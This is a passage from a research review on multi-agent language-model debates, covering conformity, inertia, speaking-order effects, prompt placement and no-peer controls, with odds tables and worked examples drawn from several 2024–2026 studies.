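Claude may also have reacted against GPT's verdict, perhaps by looking for a weakness in the explanation it had just read. But it showed no general resistance to GPT's verdicts in the simultaneous debates. In 26.5 per cent of their disputed dilemmas, Claude went from blaming both parties to blaming only the other party, which was GPT's usual verdict. In another 15.3 per cent, it went from blaming nobody to blaming only the other party. So Claude often moved towards GPT after giving its own verdict, but agreed with GPT unusually rarely when it read GPT's verdict first. GPT showed the opposite pattern with Claude. An experimenter could test whether the instructions or GPT's message caused the drop to 40 per cent by giving Claude the turn-taking prompt without showing it GPT's message.

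### Three agents in turn

When all three models spoke in turn, virtually every debate ended in consensus. When Claude went first, nearly 90 per cent ended in the first round, regardless of which model spoke second. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran simultaneous debates only with pairs of models, but these give an upper limit on how often all three would agree independently. Claude and Gemini agreed independently on 53.0 per cent of dilemmas, and all three models cannot agree more often than those two do. At least a third of the dilemmas therefore ended in immediate agreement that the models would probably not have reached independently.

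The speaking order also affected the final verdict. More than 70 per cent of debates ended with the verdict that the other party was to blame when GPT went first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT also revised its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

One of the published debates is about a man who refuses to spend his savings on a trip to Disneyland that his girlfriend calls a dealbreaker. Gemini speaks first and blames the girlfriend. Claude answers that the two simply want different things and that neither is at fault. GPT then agrees with Claude and makes much the same argument. When GPT judged dilemmas alone, it blamed nobody in only 8 to 9 per cent of them, so Claude's message may have influenced it, though it might have reached the same verdict on this dilemma anyway. Gemini repeats its verdict in round two, switches in round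 three to blaming both parties, which neither of the other models had done, and joins them in blaming nobody in round four.

### Inertia and conformity as odds

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted their multinomial logistic model of inertia and conformity to all these debates together. A verdict's score starts from the language model's general tendency to give it and the dilemma's tendency to receive it. The score rises by α if the language model gave the same verdict in the previous round, by γ₁ each time the verdict came up in an earlier round, and by γ₂ each time it has come up in the current one. Each language model has its own α, γ₁ and γ₂.

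The scores then become probabilities:

P(v) = exp(score(v)) / [sum of exp(score) over all five verdicts]

Adding γ₂ to a verdict's score multiplies its odds relative to any other verdict by exp(γ₂), the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The estimates in the first three columns of numbers come from the first version of the paper, and those in the last column come from a revised version.

| Model | Own previous verdict | Verdict from an earlier round | Verdict from the current round | Current round, revised |
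|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 | 9.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

To simplify, suppose there are only two verdicts and an agent on its own would blame the poster 20 per cent of the time. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If an earlier speaker in the same round blames the poster, an odds ratio of 9.20 raises the odds to 2.30, which is a probability of 2.30 / 3.30, or about 70 per cent. With Gemini's ratio of 5.21 the probability rises to 57 per cent, and with Claude's ratio of 1.03 it rises only to 20.5 per cent.

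Suppose GPT has the same 20 per cent tendency to blame the poster, but in a simultaneous debate. In round one it blamed the other party, and its opponent blamed the poster. In round two, GPT's inertia divides the odds of blaming the poster by 8.27, while the opponent's earlier verdict multiplies them by only 1.29, so the probability falls below 4 per cent. GPT can therefore have both the strongest inertia and the strongest conformity of the three models, because a second speaker in the first round has no verdict of its own to repeat. The workshop abstract *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation* describes GPT as two to three times more resistant to change than the other models, which roughly fits the inertia estimates but does not cover this first turn.

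The estimates suggest that GPT follows a verdict from the current round far more than one from an earlier round. But from the second round on, GPT has already given a verdict of its own, which it hasn't when it speaks second in the first round. The formula therefore can't fully separate the effect of a recent message from the effect of not having answered yet.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of an agent's earlier answer by hiding that answer from it. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a small jury simulation, made a rougher comparison between discussions with and without an opening vote. Llama-4-Scout agents changed their votes 2.0 times per run with an opening vote and 3.3 times without one. GPT-4o agents hardly changed theirs in either case (1.0 and 0.7 times).

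The formula also assumes that every earlier speaker has the same effect, whatever verdict that speaker gives. By this formula, if two earlier speakers blamed the poster in the example above, GPT's probability of doing so would rise to about 95 per cent. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on both parts of the assumption. The models it tested conformed strongly when the other participants' answer was close to their own but hardly at all when it was far away, and ten other participants often had no more influence than five.

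The estimates also do not explain why Claude agreed with GPT only 40 per cent of the time. A ratio of 1.03 implies almost no change from 66 per cent, and a fall to 40 per cent would take a ratio of about 0.34. In two variants of the formula, Claude's current-round term is −0.20, an odds ratio of 0.82, which would lower first-round agreement on the average dilemma to about 61 per cent. One of these variants, which fits the data better, also gives a verdict more weight when it matches the agent's own previous verdict. In that variant, Claude is much more likely to repeat its verdict when another speaker gives the same one. Claude's overall ratio of almost 1 may therefore combine a tendency to avoid GPT's verdict in the first round with a tendency to stick to shared verdicts later.

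### A fourth model and different instructions

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tested DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without its thinking mode, against each of the other three models in both formats. In the first round of simultaneous debates, DeepSeek blamed the other party in about 91 per cent of dilemmas, regardless of its opponent. GPT did so in 79 per cent when it faced Claude. If GPT did the same against DeepSeek, the two would agree on at least 70 per cent without reading each other's verdicts, so frequent agreement in a turn-taking debate would be weak evidence of conformity.

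For the simultaneous format, the researchers also wrote a prompt that made consensus as important as correctness. GPT changed its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. That is roughly 15 and 11 per cent of dilemmas, still well below the rates of its opponents. But more revision didn't always lead to more agreement:

| Debates without consensus | Original prompt | Consensus equally important | Adversarial prompt |
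|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |

Two agents that answer at the same time can each adopt the other's answer and end up swapping positions. They can also switch to an answer that nobody else gave. In free debates in *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of agents that yield to a majority, 414 of 648 agents that were right in round one later switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, while only 2 adopted a peer's answer. A high revision rate is therefore not enough to show conformity. Sachdeva and van Nuenen varied these goals only in the simultaneous format, so it is unknown whether a different prompt would stop GPT from following Claude when GPT speaks second.

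### Whether newer models would do the same

Each debate ran only once, and the models' verdicts vary between runs. GPT's first verdict in the simultaneous debates matched its verdict when judging alone in 85 to 87 per cent of dilemmas. The figure was 71 to 78 per cent for Claude and 53 to 54 per cent for Gemini, partly because the debate prompt affected Gemini so strongly. A rerun could easily change the result for a single dilemma, but the shares across all 1,000 should be more stable.

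The results are less certain to apply to current models. All three main models date from before mid-2025, and none reasoned at length before answering. As of October 2026, no study appears to have repeated the comparison of formats with 2026 models. A related study, *When Order Matters* (2026), finds a first-speaker bias in turn-taking debates on questions with right answers.

Recent studies differ on how firmly agents keep an answer they have already given. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of judges agreed unanimously on 39.5 per cent of candidate solutions before debating and on 95.2 per cent after seeing each other's opinions once. Two more rounds raised the share only to 99.3 per cent. The judges had given their own opinions before seeing the others', so the inertia that GPT-4.1 showed in simultaneous debates is far from universal. Yet *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually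 Change?* (2026) reports that agents switched options in only 4.1 to 5.2 per cent of turns and kept their initial option over a whole debate in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons.

The Reddit debates also allowed only five verdicts, so an agent that partly agreed with an earlier speaker still had to choose the same verdict or a different one. An agent making an open-ended proposal could keep the useful parts of an earlier one and change the rest, as Leila did with Noah's rejected itinerary in one of Kikuta's trip-planning meetings.

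## Who gains from speaking first and who from speaking last

Suppose three agents have to agree on how much to spend on a leaving present. Without reading each other's messages, they would propose 20, 50 and 80 euros. In a turn-taking discussion, the first speaker proposes its own figure. Each later speaker gives a weight of 0.7 to the average of the earlier proposals and a weight of 0.3 to its own figure. If the agents speak in the order 20, 50, 80, the second one proposes

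0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29

and the third proposes

0.7 × (20 + 29) / 2 + 0.3 × 80 = 41.15

| Order | First proposal | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 80 | 20 | 29 | 41.15 | 30.05 |
| 80, 50, 20 | 80 | 71 | 58.85 | 69.95 |
| All independent | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

Reversing the order moves the average from about 30 euros to about 70, although no agent has changed what it wants. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the figures that the first, second and third speakers would have chosen alone, the average proposal is

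0.765 f₁ + 0.135 f₂ + 0.1 f₃

The first speaker's preference counts more than three times as much as the other two speakers' preferences combined, because it affects the average directly and again through both later proposals.

Real agents don't average with fixed weights. They may reject the first proposal or use it to find out what the others want, and either response can make speaking early a disadvantage. In the experiments on speaking order, an early turn sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

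### A strong agent before or after two weak ones

In *When Order Matters* (September 2026), Xu, Hooi and Qiao tested teams of three agents, two running on the same weaker model and one on a stronger model. They paired five weak models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and Ministral 14B) with two strong ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash), making ten combinations. Each team debated 798 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the strong agent speaking first in every round and once with it speaking last. After four rounds, the majority of the agents' final answers determined the team's answer.

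The questions came from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, and AQuA-RAT has algebra word problems.

To find out which side prevailed, the researchers also had every model answer every question alone. They then kept only the questions on which the strong and weak models' solo answers differed and the debate ended with one of those two answers. About 45 per cent of questions met both conditions. On these questions,

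influence of the strong agent = debates that ended with its solo answer / all debates counted

The weak side's influence is 100 per cent minus the strong side's. The table gives averages over the ten combinations.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
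| GPQA Diamond | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |
| All four | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

The strong agent had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last in all 40 pairings of a model combination with a benchmark, but the size of the difference varied widely. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the weak model and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the strong one, the strong agent's influence on SuperGPQA was 80.49 per cent when it went first and 21.95 per cent when it went last. With Mistral Small and Gemini 2.5 Flash on AQuA-RAT, the figures were 61.54 and 61.40 per cent.

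The order mattered less when the strong model was much better than the weak one. On average, the strong model had a lead of 21 percentage points in solo accuracy. According to a regression Xu and colleagues fitted to the results, speaking first would add about 25 points of influence for a strong model with a 10-point lead and about 16 points for one with a 35-point lead.

Accuracy changed far less than influence. It was higher with the strong agent first in 30 of the 40 pairings, lower in eight and equal in two. Influence fell by 21 points on 45 per cent of the questions, so the winner changed on nine or ten questions in every hundred, but accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points. On many of the questions where the winner changed, either both answers must have been wrong or the weak model's answer must have been right. Even with the strong agent last, the teams did better than the strong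 model alone, which got 62.32 per cent right.

One debate shows how an answer can disappear. A key, in mechanical engineering, is a small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft, and a SuperGPQA question asks which measurement determines the standard size of key to use. Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave their answer too, with much the same justification, and all three kept it until the end. The right answer never entered the transcript, so someone reading the debate would see three agents that had agreed from the start. (With a prompt that made it less agreeable, the strong agent kept its own answer and won over the other two.)

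### An early turn or two opponents

This experiment doesn't isolate first-speaker bias, because speaking order also changes how many messages from the other side an agent reads before its first answer. The strong agent reads two messages from the weak side if it speaks last, but if it speaks first, the next agent reads only one from the strong side. The strong agent may therefore lose influence because it speaks late, because two agents have already agreed with each other, or both.

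The two weak agents are also copies of one model, and the second has read the first one's answer. Their agreement is therefore little better evidence than a single answer, but the strong agent sees two speakers agreeing. Two weak agents built on different models might have disagreed more often, which would have made it easier for the strong agent to keep its own answer.

Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the weak agents next to each other, so that one replied directly to the other in both orders. This makes the two orders easier to compare but leaves out the order weak, strong, weak, in which the strong agent would read one opposing answer before giving its own. If its influence stayed near 80 per cent, a single earlier speaker would do little harm and the second weak agent would be responsible for most of the loss. A debate between one weak and one strong agent would be a simpler test,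 but it couldn't be decided by majority vote.

The weak agents' inertia is another possible cause. The weak agents hold two of the three votes, so the strong agent can win a disagreement only if at least one of them adopts its answer. They read that answer before giving their own if the strong agent speaks first, but both have already committed to an answer if it speaks last. In the moral dilemmas, GPT-4.1 similarly tended to follow an earlier speaker but rarely gave up a verdict it had already stated. Counting how often the strong agent abandons its solo answer in round one would help separate the two explanations. If it usually kept that answer and lost anyway, the weak agents' inertia would be the better explanation.

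The 21 points are therefore the effect of moving the strong agent from one end of the speaking order to the other in this kind of team. Anyone who builds such teams needs to know that number, but it is probably larger than the effect of an early turn alone.

### Political debates in all six orders

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested all six possible speaking orders for three agents. The agents had the personas of a Republican, a Democrat and a politically neutral American, and in the basic setup all three ran on Llama 3.2. Each debate consisted of opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. The topics were abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each statement agreed with a position on the topic.

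Speaking order affected the average ratings on abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010). Such differences would rarely arise by chance, but the p-values don't measure their size. The effect appeared mostly in the opening statements and first rounds. All agents leaned further right when the Republican opened the debate and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

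The early effect may have faded because the opening statement was only one of 36 messages by the end. The personas probably helped too, because a Republican agent has instructions to keep arguing the Republican side, which keeps its view in the debate even if the Democrat opened. Agents in the multiple-choice debates have no such instructions, so when one adopts the others' answer, its original answer may never come up again.

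Another possibility is that the instruction to close the debate changed the final ratings. In a separate test, Bandaru and colleagues compared debates that had an announced closing statement with debates that ended on an ordinary round. They divided each agent's last shift in attitude by the distance between its opening attitude and its average attitude in the middle rounds. For the Republican agents, the average ratio was −2.18 with an announced closing and −0.03 without one. The minus sign means that the last statement was further from the opening position than the middle rounds were. If the announcement can shift the Republican agents' attitudes this much, it might also hide a remaining difference caused by speaking order. The ratings from the last ordinary rounds would better show whether the effect of speaking order had disappeared.

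In their main experiments, Bandaru and colleagues had the neutral agent speak first so that neither partisan would set the tone. This was a sensible precaution for a study of political bias, and it would have mattered even more in a program that ended the discussion after the opening statements or the first apparent agreement.

### Discussion initiators in 2024

Earlier work pointed to a strong advantage for the agent that opens a discussion. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had groups of five GPT-3.5-Turbo agents, each with a persona of a different nationality, discuss survey questions about international relations, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent first answered in private. A chat manager then chose who spoke next, and the discussion lasted until an agent asked to end it. The manager summarised the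 group's decision, and each agent answered again in private.

The group's decision often matched the view expressed by the opening speaker, or initiator. This happened at every level of initial disagreement, from groups in which all five agents had privately given the same answer to groups in which all five answers differed. The initiator had less influence in more divided groups, and less when agents were instructed to defend their own positions than when they were instructed to collaborate.

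But the match between initiator and group is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Initiators often opened with a different view from the one they had given in private, after reading only who would be taking part. An agent with a Bulgarian persona might see that Italian, French and Polish agents are present, guess what they think and open with that view. Initiators tended to switch to the most common answer in the group, although they had not seen the others' private answers. If an initiator has already guessed the majority view, the group can agree with the initiator without having been influenced by it.

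The chat manager may also have picked initiators whose nationality suited the question. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Its most useful lesson for later experiments is to record an agent's private answer before telling it who else is in the discussion.

### Why later itineraries passed more often

Kikuta found the opposite of a first-speaker advantage among the Qwen3.5-9B trip planners. For this test, the 50 meetings at each level of conflict used a fixed speaking order instead of invitations. Each meeting ran three times so that each persona spoke once in each of the three positions, for a total of 450 runs.

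When the participants' preferences matched, all three speakers' proposals had similar chances of passing. When preferences were mixed or in conflict, the second and third speakers' proposals passed significantly more often than the first speaker's.

Kikuta suggests that later speakers know more. The first participant has to propose an itinerary without knowing what the others want. Those who speak later have read the earlier proposals, seen how the others voted and learned what they objected to. Consistent with this, most of the first speakers' accepted proposals came after they had asked the others for their opinions, while later speakers often made successful proposals without asking.

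The spending example shows how this works if each agent has limits that only it knows. Suppose the agent that wants to spend 20 euros would accept up to 40, the one that wants 50 would accept anything between 35 and 65, and the one that wants 80 would accept no less than 40. The first agent proposes 20, and the other two object that it is too little. The second proposes 50, and the first replies that 40 is its limit. The third can now work out that 40 is the only amount everyone would accept, so it proposes 40 and the proposal passes.

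In this example, the third agent is the only one whose proposal is accepted, but it also ends up furthest from its own preference. It gives up 40 euros, while the first agent gives up 20 and the second 10. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is getting its way. An accepted itinerary may consist mostly of an earlier speaker's ideas, as when Leila proposed a plan on Noah's behalf. To find out which speaking position is best, an experimenter would have to compare the same persona's satisfaction with the final itinerary when it speaks first, second and third.

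The results also don't separate the effect of having more information from the effect of speaking order itself. All three participants speak in every round, so the first speaker's later proposals can draw on the same objections as everyone else's. Its average acceptance rate combines these with its uninformed opening proposals, so the disadvantage of the first proposal may be larger than the average suggests. If the program gave every participant a list of the others' wishes before the meeting, and the later speakers' advantage disappeared, that would be good evidence that information caused it.

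### Where a message stands in the prompt

An agent's message has a place in the order of speaking and a place in the text that the next agent reads. These are the same in most turn-taking discussions, but when agents speak simultaneously, the program can paste a round's messages into the next prompt in any order.

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, compared the usual fixed arrangement of agents with one in which those whose first answers were correct came last. Ten agents answered a question independently, then each received the others' answers and gave a new one. Putting the correct agents last raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logical deduction from 41.2 to 64.0 per cent, and that of a small DeepSeek-R1 model on geometric shapes from 65.2 to 89.6 per cent. Models that were already more accurate gained less. GPT-4o mini went from 87.2 to 90.4 per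 cent on logical deduction, and Qwen-Plus stayed at 94.0 per cent.

A second experiment made the effect of placement easier to see. For each of three logic puzzles, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B and showed them to the same model, varying only their arrangement. The table gives the percentage of new answers that were correct, with each figure based on 50 attempts.

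| Puzzle | 40 correct, then 40 wrong | Alternating | 40 wrong, then 40 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of vehicles | 0% | 56% | 94% |
| Prices of fruit | 4% | 44% | 100% |
| Books on a shelf | 2% | 14% | 78% |

The model read equal numbers of correct and wrong answers each time and usually agreed with whichever came second. After 40 correct answers, ten wrong ones were enough to reduce accuracy to between 20 and 52 per cent, depending on the puzzle. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also tended to favour the later answers. But the tests covered only three puzzles and two small models, and few real discussions contain 80 complete solutions. The effect may be weaker when a prompt is short enough for a model to take all of it into account.

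Outside an experiment, no one knows in advance which answers are correct, so Zhang and colleagues tried putting the majority answer last. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logical deduction to 50.0 per cent, but the gain was less than half of that achieved when the correct answers were known. Putting the majority answer last also gives the majority even more influence when it is wrong.

The first speaker can have an advantage, as in *When Order Matters*, even if agents give the least weight to the message at the top of the transcript. In a turn-taking discussion, the first message influences the ones after it. By the time the third agent reads the transcript, the latest message may already repeat the first speaker's answer.

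The spending example shows how strong this indirect effect can be. Suppose the third agent ignores the first proposal and gives the whole weight of 0.7 to the most recent one. In the order 20, 50, 80, it then proposes 0.7 × 29 + 0.3 × 80 = 44.3 euros, and the average of the three proposals rises from 30.05 to 31.1 euros. Ignoring the first proposal barely reduces the first speaker's advantage, because the second proposal is already close to it.

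Zhang and colleagues' agents couldn't influence each other's opening answers in this way, because each agent wrote its own independently. To measure both effects in one experiment, a researcher could vary who speaks first and, separately, shuffle the messages in each prompt. The researcher would have to label each message with its speaker's name and remove phrases such as "I agree with the last speaker". None of the studies here varies speaking order and message order independently.

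### When an early or a late turn is better

How the group turns its proposals into a decision also matters. If the group in the spending example adopts the last proposal instead of the average, the first speaker may lose its advantage. With a weight of w on the average of the earlier proposals, the third proposal is

w(1 + w)/2 · f₁ + w(1 − w)/2 · f₂ + (1 − w) · f₃

If w is 0.7, the first speaker's preference has a weight of 0.595 and the third speaker's has 0.3, so speaking first is still better. If w is 0.5, the weights are 0.375 and 0.5, so the third speaker has more influence. The two weights are equal when w is about 0.56. If the group takes the average instead, the first speaker has the most influence at any w above 0.

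Speaking early should therefore help most when later agents weigh earlier messages heavily and have not yet committed to their own answers. Multiple-choice debates with a final vote fit this well, particularly if agents drop their own answers without mentioning them. The advantage should shrink when personas keep each side arguing for many rounds, or when later speakers are much better at the task.

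A late turn should be more valuable when a good proposal depends on information only the other agents have, such as a budget or a dislike of museums, and when the group votes on each proposal separately. The benefit disappears when the agents' preferences match, as happened in Kikuta's aligned meetings. The advantage comes from having heard the objections, so a first speaker can gain much of it by asking questions before proposing.

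It is harder to predict which speaker a judge would favour after reading the whole transcript. The last speaker's message is closest to the end of the judge's prompt, where Zhang and colleagues' models gave answers the most weight. But if the last speaker has adopted the first speaker's answer, that placement helps the first speaker.

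## How much agreement arises without hearing the others

An agent that changes its answer after reading a discussion may have done so only because it answered the question a second time. No-peer controls measure how often agents change their answers without reading a discussion, and how often they reach the same answer without seeing each other's responses.

### Copies that agree before they talk

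Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o separately answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. All five copies gave the same answer to 3,852 questions, or 79 per cent, but they still disagreed on the other 1,048. Five copies of Qwen3-Plus agreed on 93 per cent of the questions, five of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 97 per cent, and five of Llama-3-8B on almost 99 per cent.

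If the five GPT-4o agents had answered in turn, most of their discussions would have looked like quick and complete agreement even if every agent had ignored the one before it. The study's counts of correct answers imply that all five independently gave the same wrong answer to roughly 560 questions.

### Asking an agent again

An experimenter can separate several causes of a changed answer by varying what the agent sees when it answers again. Hao and colleagues used four versions:

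| What the agent sees | What this version adds |
|---|---|
| The question, its own earlier answer and a request to answer again | The model's ordinary instability |
| The same, but with a request to reconsider | The effect of inviting doubt |
| The request to reconsider and the other agents' answers | The effect of knowing what the others chose |
| All of the above and the other agents' reasoning | The effect of their arguments |

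They compared the first two versions on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. When GPT-4o answered from scratch several times, two answers to the same question differed in 22.4 per cent of cases. When it was shown its earlier answer and asked to answer again, it changed only 8.8 per cent of its answers, which suggests some inertia. Asking it to "reconsider" raised this to 16.7 per cent, so the change of wording alone added about eight percentage points, without any peers. A debate prompt that asks agents to reconsider in light of the others' answers combines the effect of that wording with the effect of the answers.

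### Sorting 5,200 second answers

For their main experiment, Hao and colleagues took the MMLU-Pro questions on which the GPT-4o agents disagreed. Eight of these lacked data for the second round, which left 1,040 questions and, with five agents each, 5,200 cases. In every case, the researchers asked the agent to reconsider its first answer in each of three separate runs. The agent changed its answer in 36.98 per cent of cases when it reflected alone, 46.85 per cent when it saw the others' answers, and 50.56 per cent when it also saw their reasoning.

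More than half of the agents that changed their answer after seeing the others' answers also changed it when they reflected alone, though not always to the same answer. Without the solitary run, all of the 46.85 per cent might be mistaken for conformity. The table sorts the 5,200 cases by the first condition that was enough to change the answer.

| What the agent did | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
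|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reflecting alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Stable alone, but moved to a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Stable in both of these runs, but moved to a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |
| Other patterns | 143 | | | |

Of the 3,277 agents that were stable alone, 960 (29.30 per cent) switched to a peer's answer after seeing the others' answers. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity.

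Some of the 960 moves counted as conformity probably are not. An agent that kept its answer in one solitary run might have changed it in a second, and because the other agents are copies of the same model, its new answer would often match one of theirs by chance. The definition also misses some conformity, because it excludes every agent that changed its answer when alone, even if its peers influenced which answer it chose in the discussion. Using several solitary runs per agent instead of one would reduce both errors.

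A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that peers' answers influence an agent's own. Hao and colleagues picked 250 cases in which an agent had given a wrong answer and kept it when reflecting alone. They showed each agent four sets of constructed peer answers to the same question. When none of the four peers was correct, 5.6 per cent of the agents found the right answer. The share rose to 14.0 per cent with one correct peer, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent with three. The question and the agent's first answer stayed the same across the sets, so instability can't explain the increase.

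The 29.30 per cent figure also covers only questions on which the copies already disagreed, where GPT-4o was presumably unsure. In a larger test, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus reconsidered answers that both had got right, when three of four peers gave the same wrong answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in only 5.05 per cent of 14,055 cases, and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91 per cent.

### A correct peer, and a vote that stays the same

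Peers can correct an agent only if at least one of them has the right answer. Of the 1,811 agents that were wrong and stable when answering alone, 49.2 per cent had no correct peer, so conforming could at best replace one wrong answer with another. Only 11.3 per cent had a correct majority among their peers.

To compare corrections with new errors fairly, Hao and colleagues counted only wrong agents with at least one correct peer, and compared them with right agents whose answers were shared by the same number of peers. When two of the four peers shared the agent's answer, 34.0 per cent of wrong agents moved to the right answer, while 22.4 per cent of right agents moved to a wrong one. Averaged over all levels of support, the figures were about 33 and 24 per cent, so the agents weren't simply responding to how many peers agreed with them. But when no peer shared an agent's answer, right agents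 moved to a wrong answer more often (68.4 per cent) than wrong agents corrected themselves (60.1 per cent).

On the disputed questions, the agents' individual accuracy rose from 36.88 per cent at first to 42.17 per cent after solitary reflection and 45.87 per cent after they read the others' reasoning. But across all 4,900 questions, the accuracy of the majority vote was the same after solitary reflection as after a full exchange of reasoning, at 77.35 per cent, up from 76.22 per cent before any second answer. Compared with solitary reflection, the exchange turned 107 wrong majority answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones. It also used 57 per cent more tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

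Among agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning, new errors slightly outnumbered corrections. A separate test used 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The researchers told GPT-4o that it had previously given the correct answer and then showed it one peer with a wrong answer.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
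|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and vague text that would fit any question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models chose the wrong answer most often when it came with a specific argument, while vague text apparently made DeepSeek more resistant. GPT-4o's high rates may partly reflect a return to its own preference, because in 193 of the 500 cases the peer's wrong answer was the one GPT-4o had originally given.

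### When solitary answers are more unstable than social ones

Models differed widely in the share of answers they changed without hearing from peers. The last column of this table is calculated from the counts that Hao and colleagues report.

| Model | Changed when reflecting alone | Moved to a peer's answer, if stable alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.98% | 29.30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.91% | about 22% |
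| Qwen3-Plus | 74.07% | about 39% |

Qwen3-Plus changed almost three quarters of its answers when it reflected alone, but only 47.83 per cent when it saw its peers' answers. Subtracting the first figure from the second would give a peer effect of minus 26 percentage points, even though many of the agents that were stable alone moved to a peer's answer. Seeing peers' answers may have led Qwen3-Plus to keep its answer on some questions and change it on others. This is a good reason to record what each agent does in each condition, not only the totals.

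All of these results come from simultaneous discussions with one exchange, in which every agent answered before seeing the others' answers. On GPQA Diamond, shuffling the order of the peers' answers lowered strict conformity only from 29.15 to 27.22 per cent. In the moral dilemmas, GPT-4.1 followed other speakers far more readily when it had not yet answered, so 29.30 per cent could easily be too low for turn-taking discussions.

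### Six agents with the other voices removed

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, removed the peers from a turn-taking discussion. In the full discussion, agents with the personas of Korean citizens debated policy questions such as whether environmental protection should come before economic growth. Each room had six agents, three on each side, all running on the same model. They spoke once per round in random order for three rounds, and read the full transcript before speaking. The researchers surveyed each agent's position before the debate and after every round, and kept the answers out of the transcript.

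They then ran the same rooms as sealed monologues, in which each agent speaks just as often but sees only its own earlier messages. The table shows how many of the six GPT-6-sol agents ended on the first of the two sides. Every room started with three on each side.

| Question | Debate | Monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
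| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits or cash support for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier home loans or reserved housing for families | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Agents reached almost the same majorities in monologues, where they heard no other agents, as they did in debates. Across the six models, 39 to 44 per cent of agents changed sides in the monologues, compared with 41 to 50 per cent in the debates. Without the monologues, the debates would have looked like strong evidence of persuasion, because on most questions an evenly split group ended nearly unanimous, and later messages increasingly responded to specific points that others had made.

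For five of the models (GPT-6-sol, GPT-6-luna, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude-Haiku-5.5), the average difference between debate and monologue was reliably smaller than half an agent per room. Qwen-3.8-flash was the exception, though its 90 per cent interval was only 0.16 to 0.68 agents. Peers can matter much more on other tasks. In a replay of discussions of a Wason reasoning puzzle, hiding peers' messages made a large difference in one mode.

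### The peer effect that remains

An average can hide influence that goes in both directions. If one debate ends with two agents on the first side and another with four, while both monologues end with three, the averages are identical even though peers changed both rooms. Jang and colleagues therefore compared each debate with the monologue of the same room. Because two runs of the same monologue also differ by chance, they subtracted that difference:

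remaining peer effect = |debate − monologue| − |monologue − repeated monologue|

The effect averaged 0.32 agents per room for GPT-6-sol and from about 0.2 to 0.6 for the other models. It was clearly above zero in five of the six models. GPT-6-sol's largest effect was 1.20 agents, on the question about penalties and voluntary efforts. This was the only question on which no more than 65 per cent of its personas had chosen the same option in the first survey.

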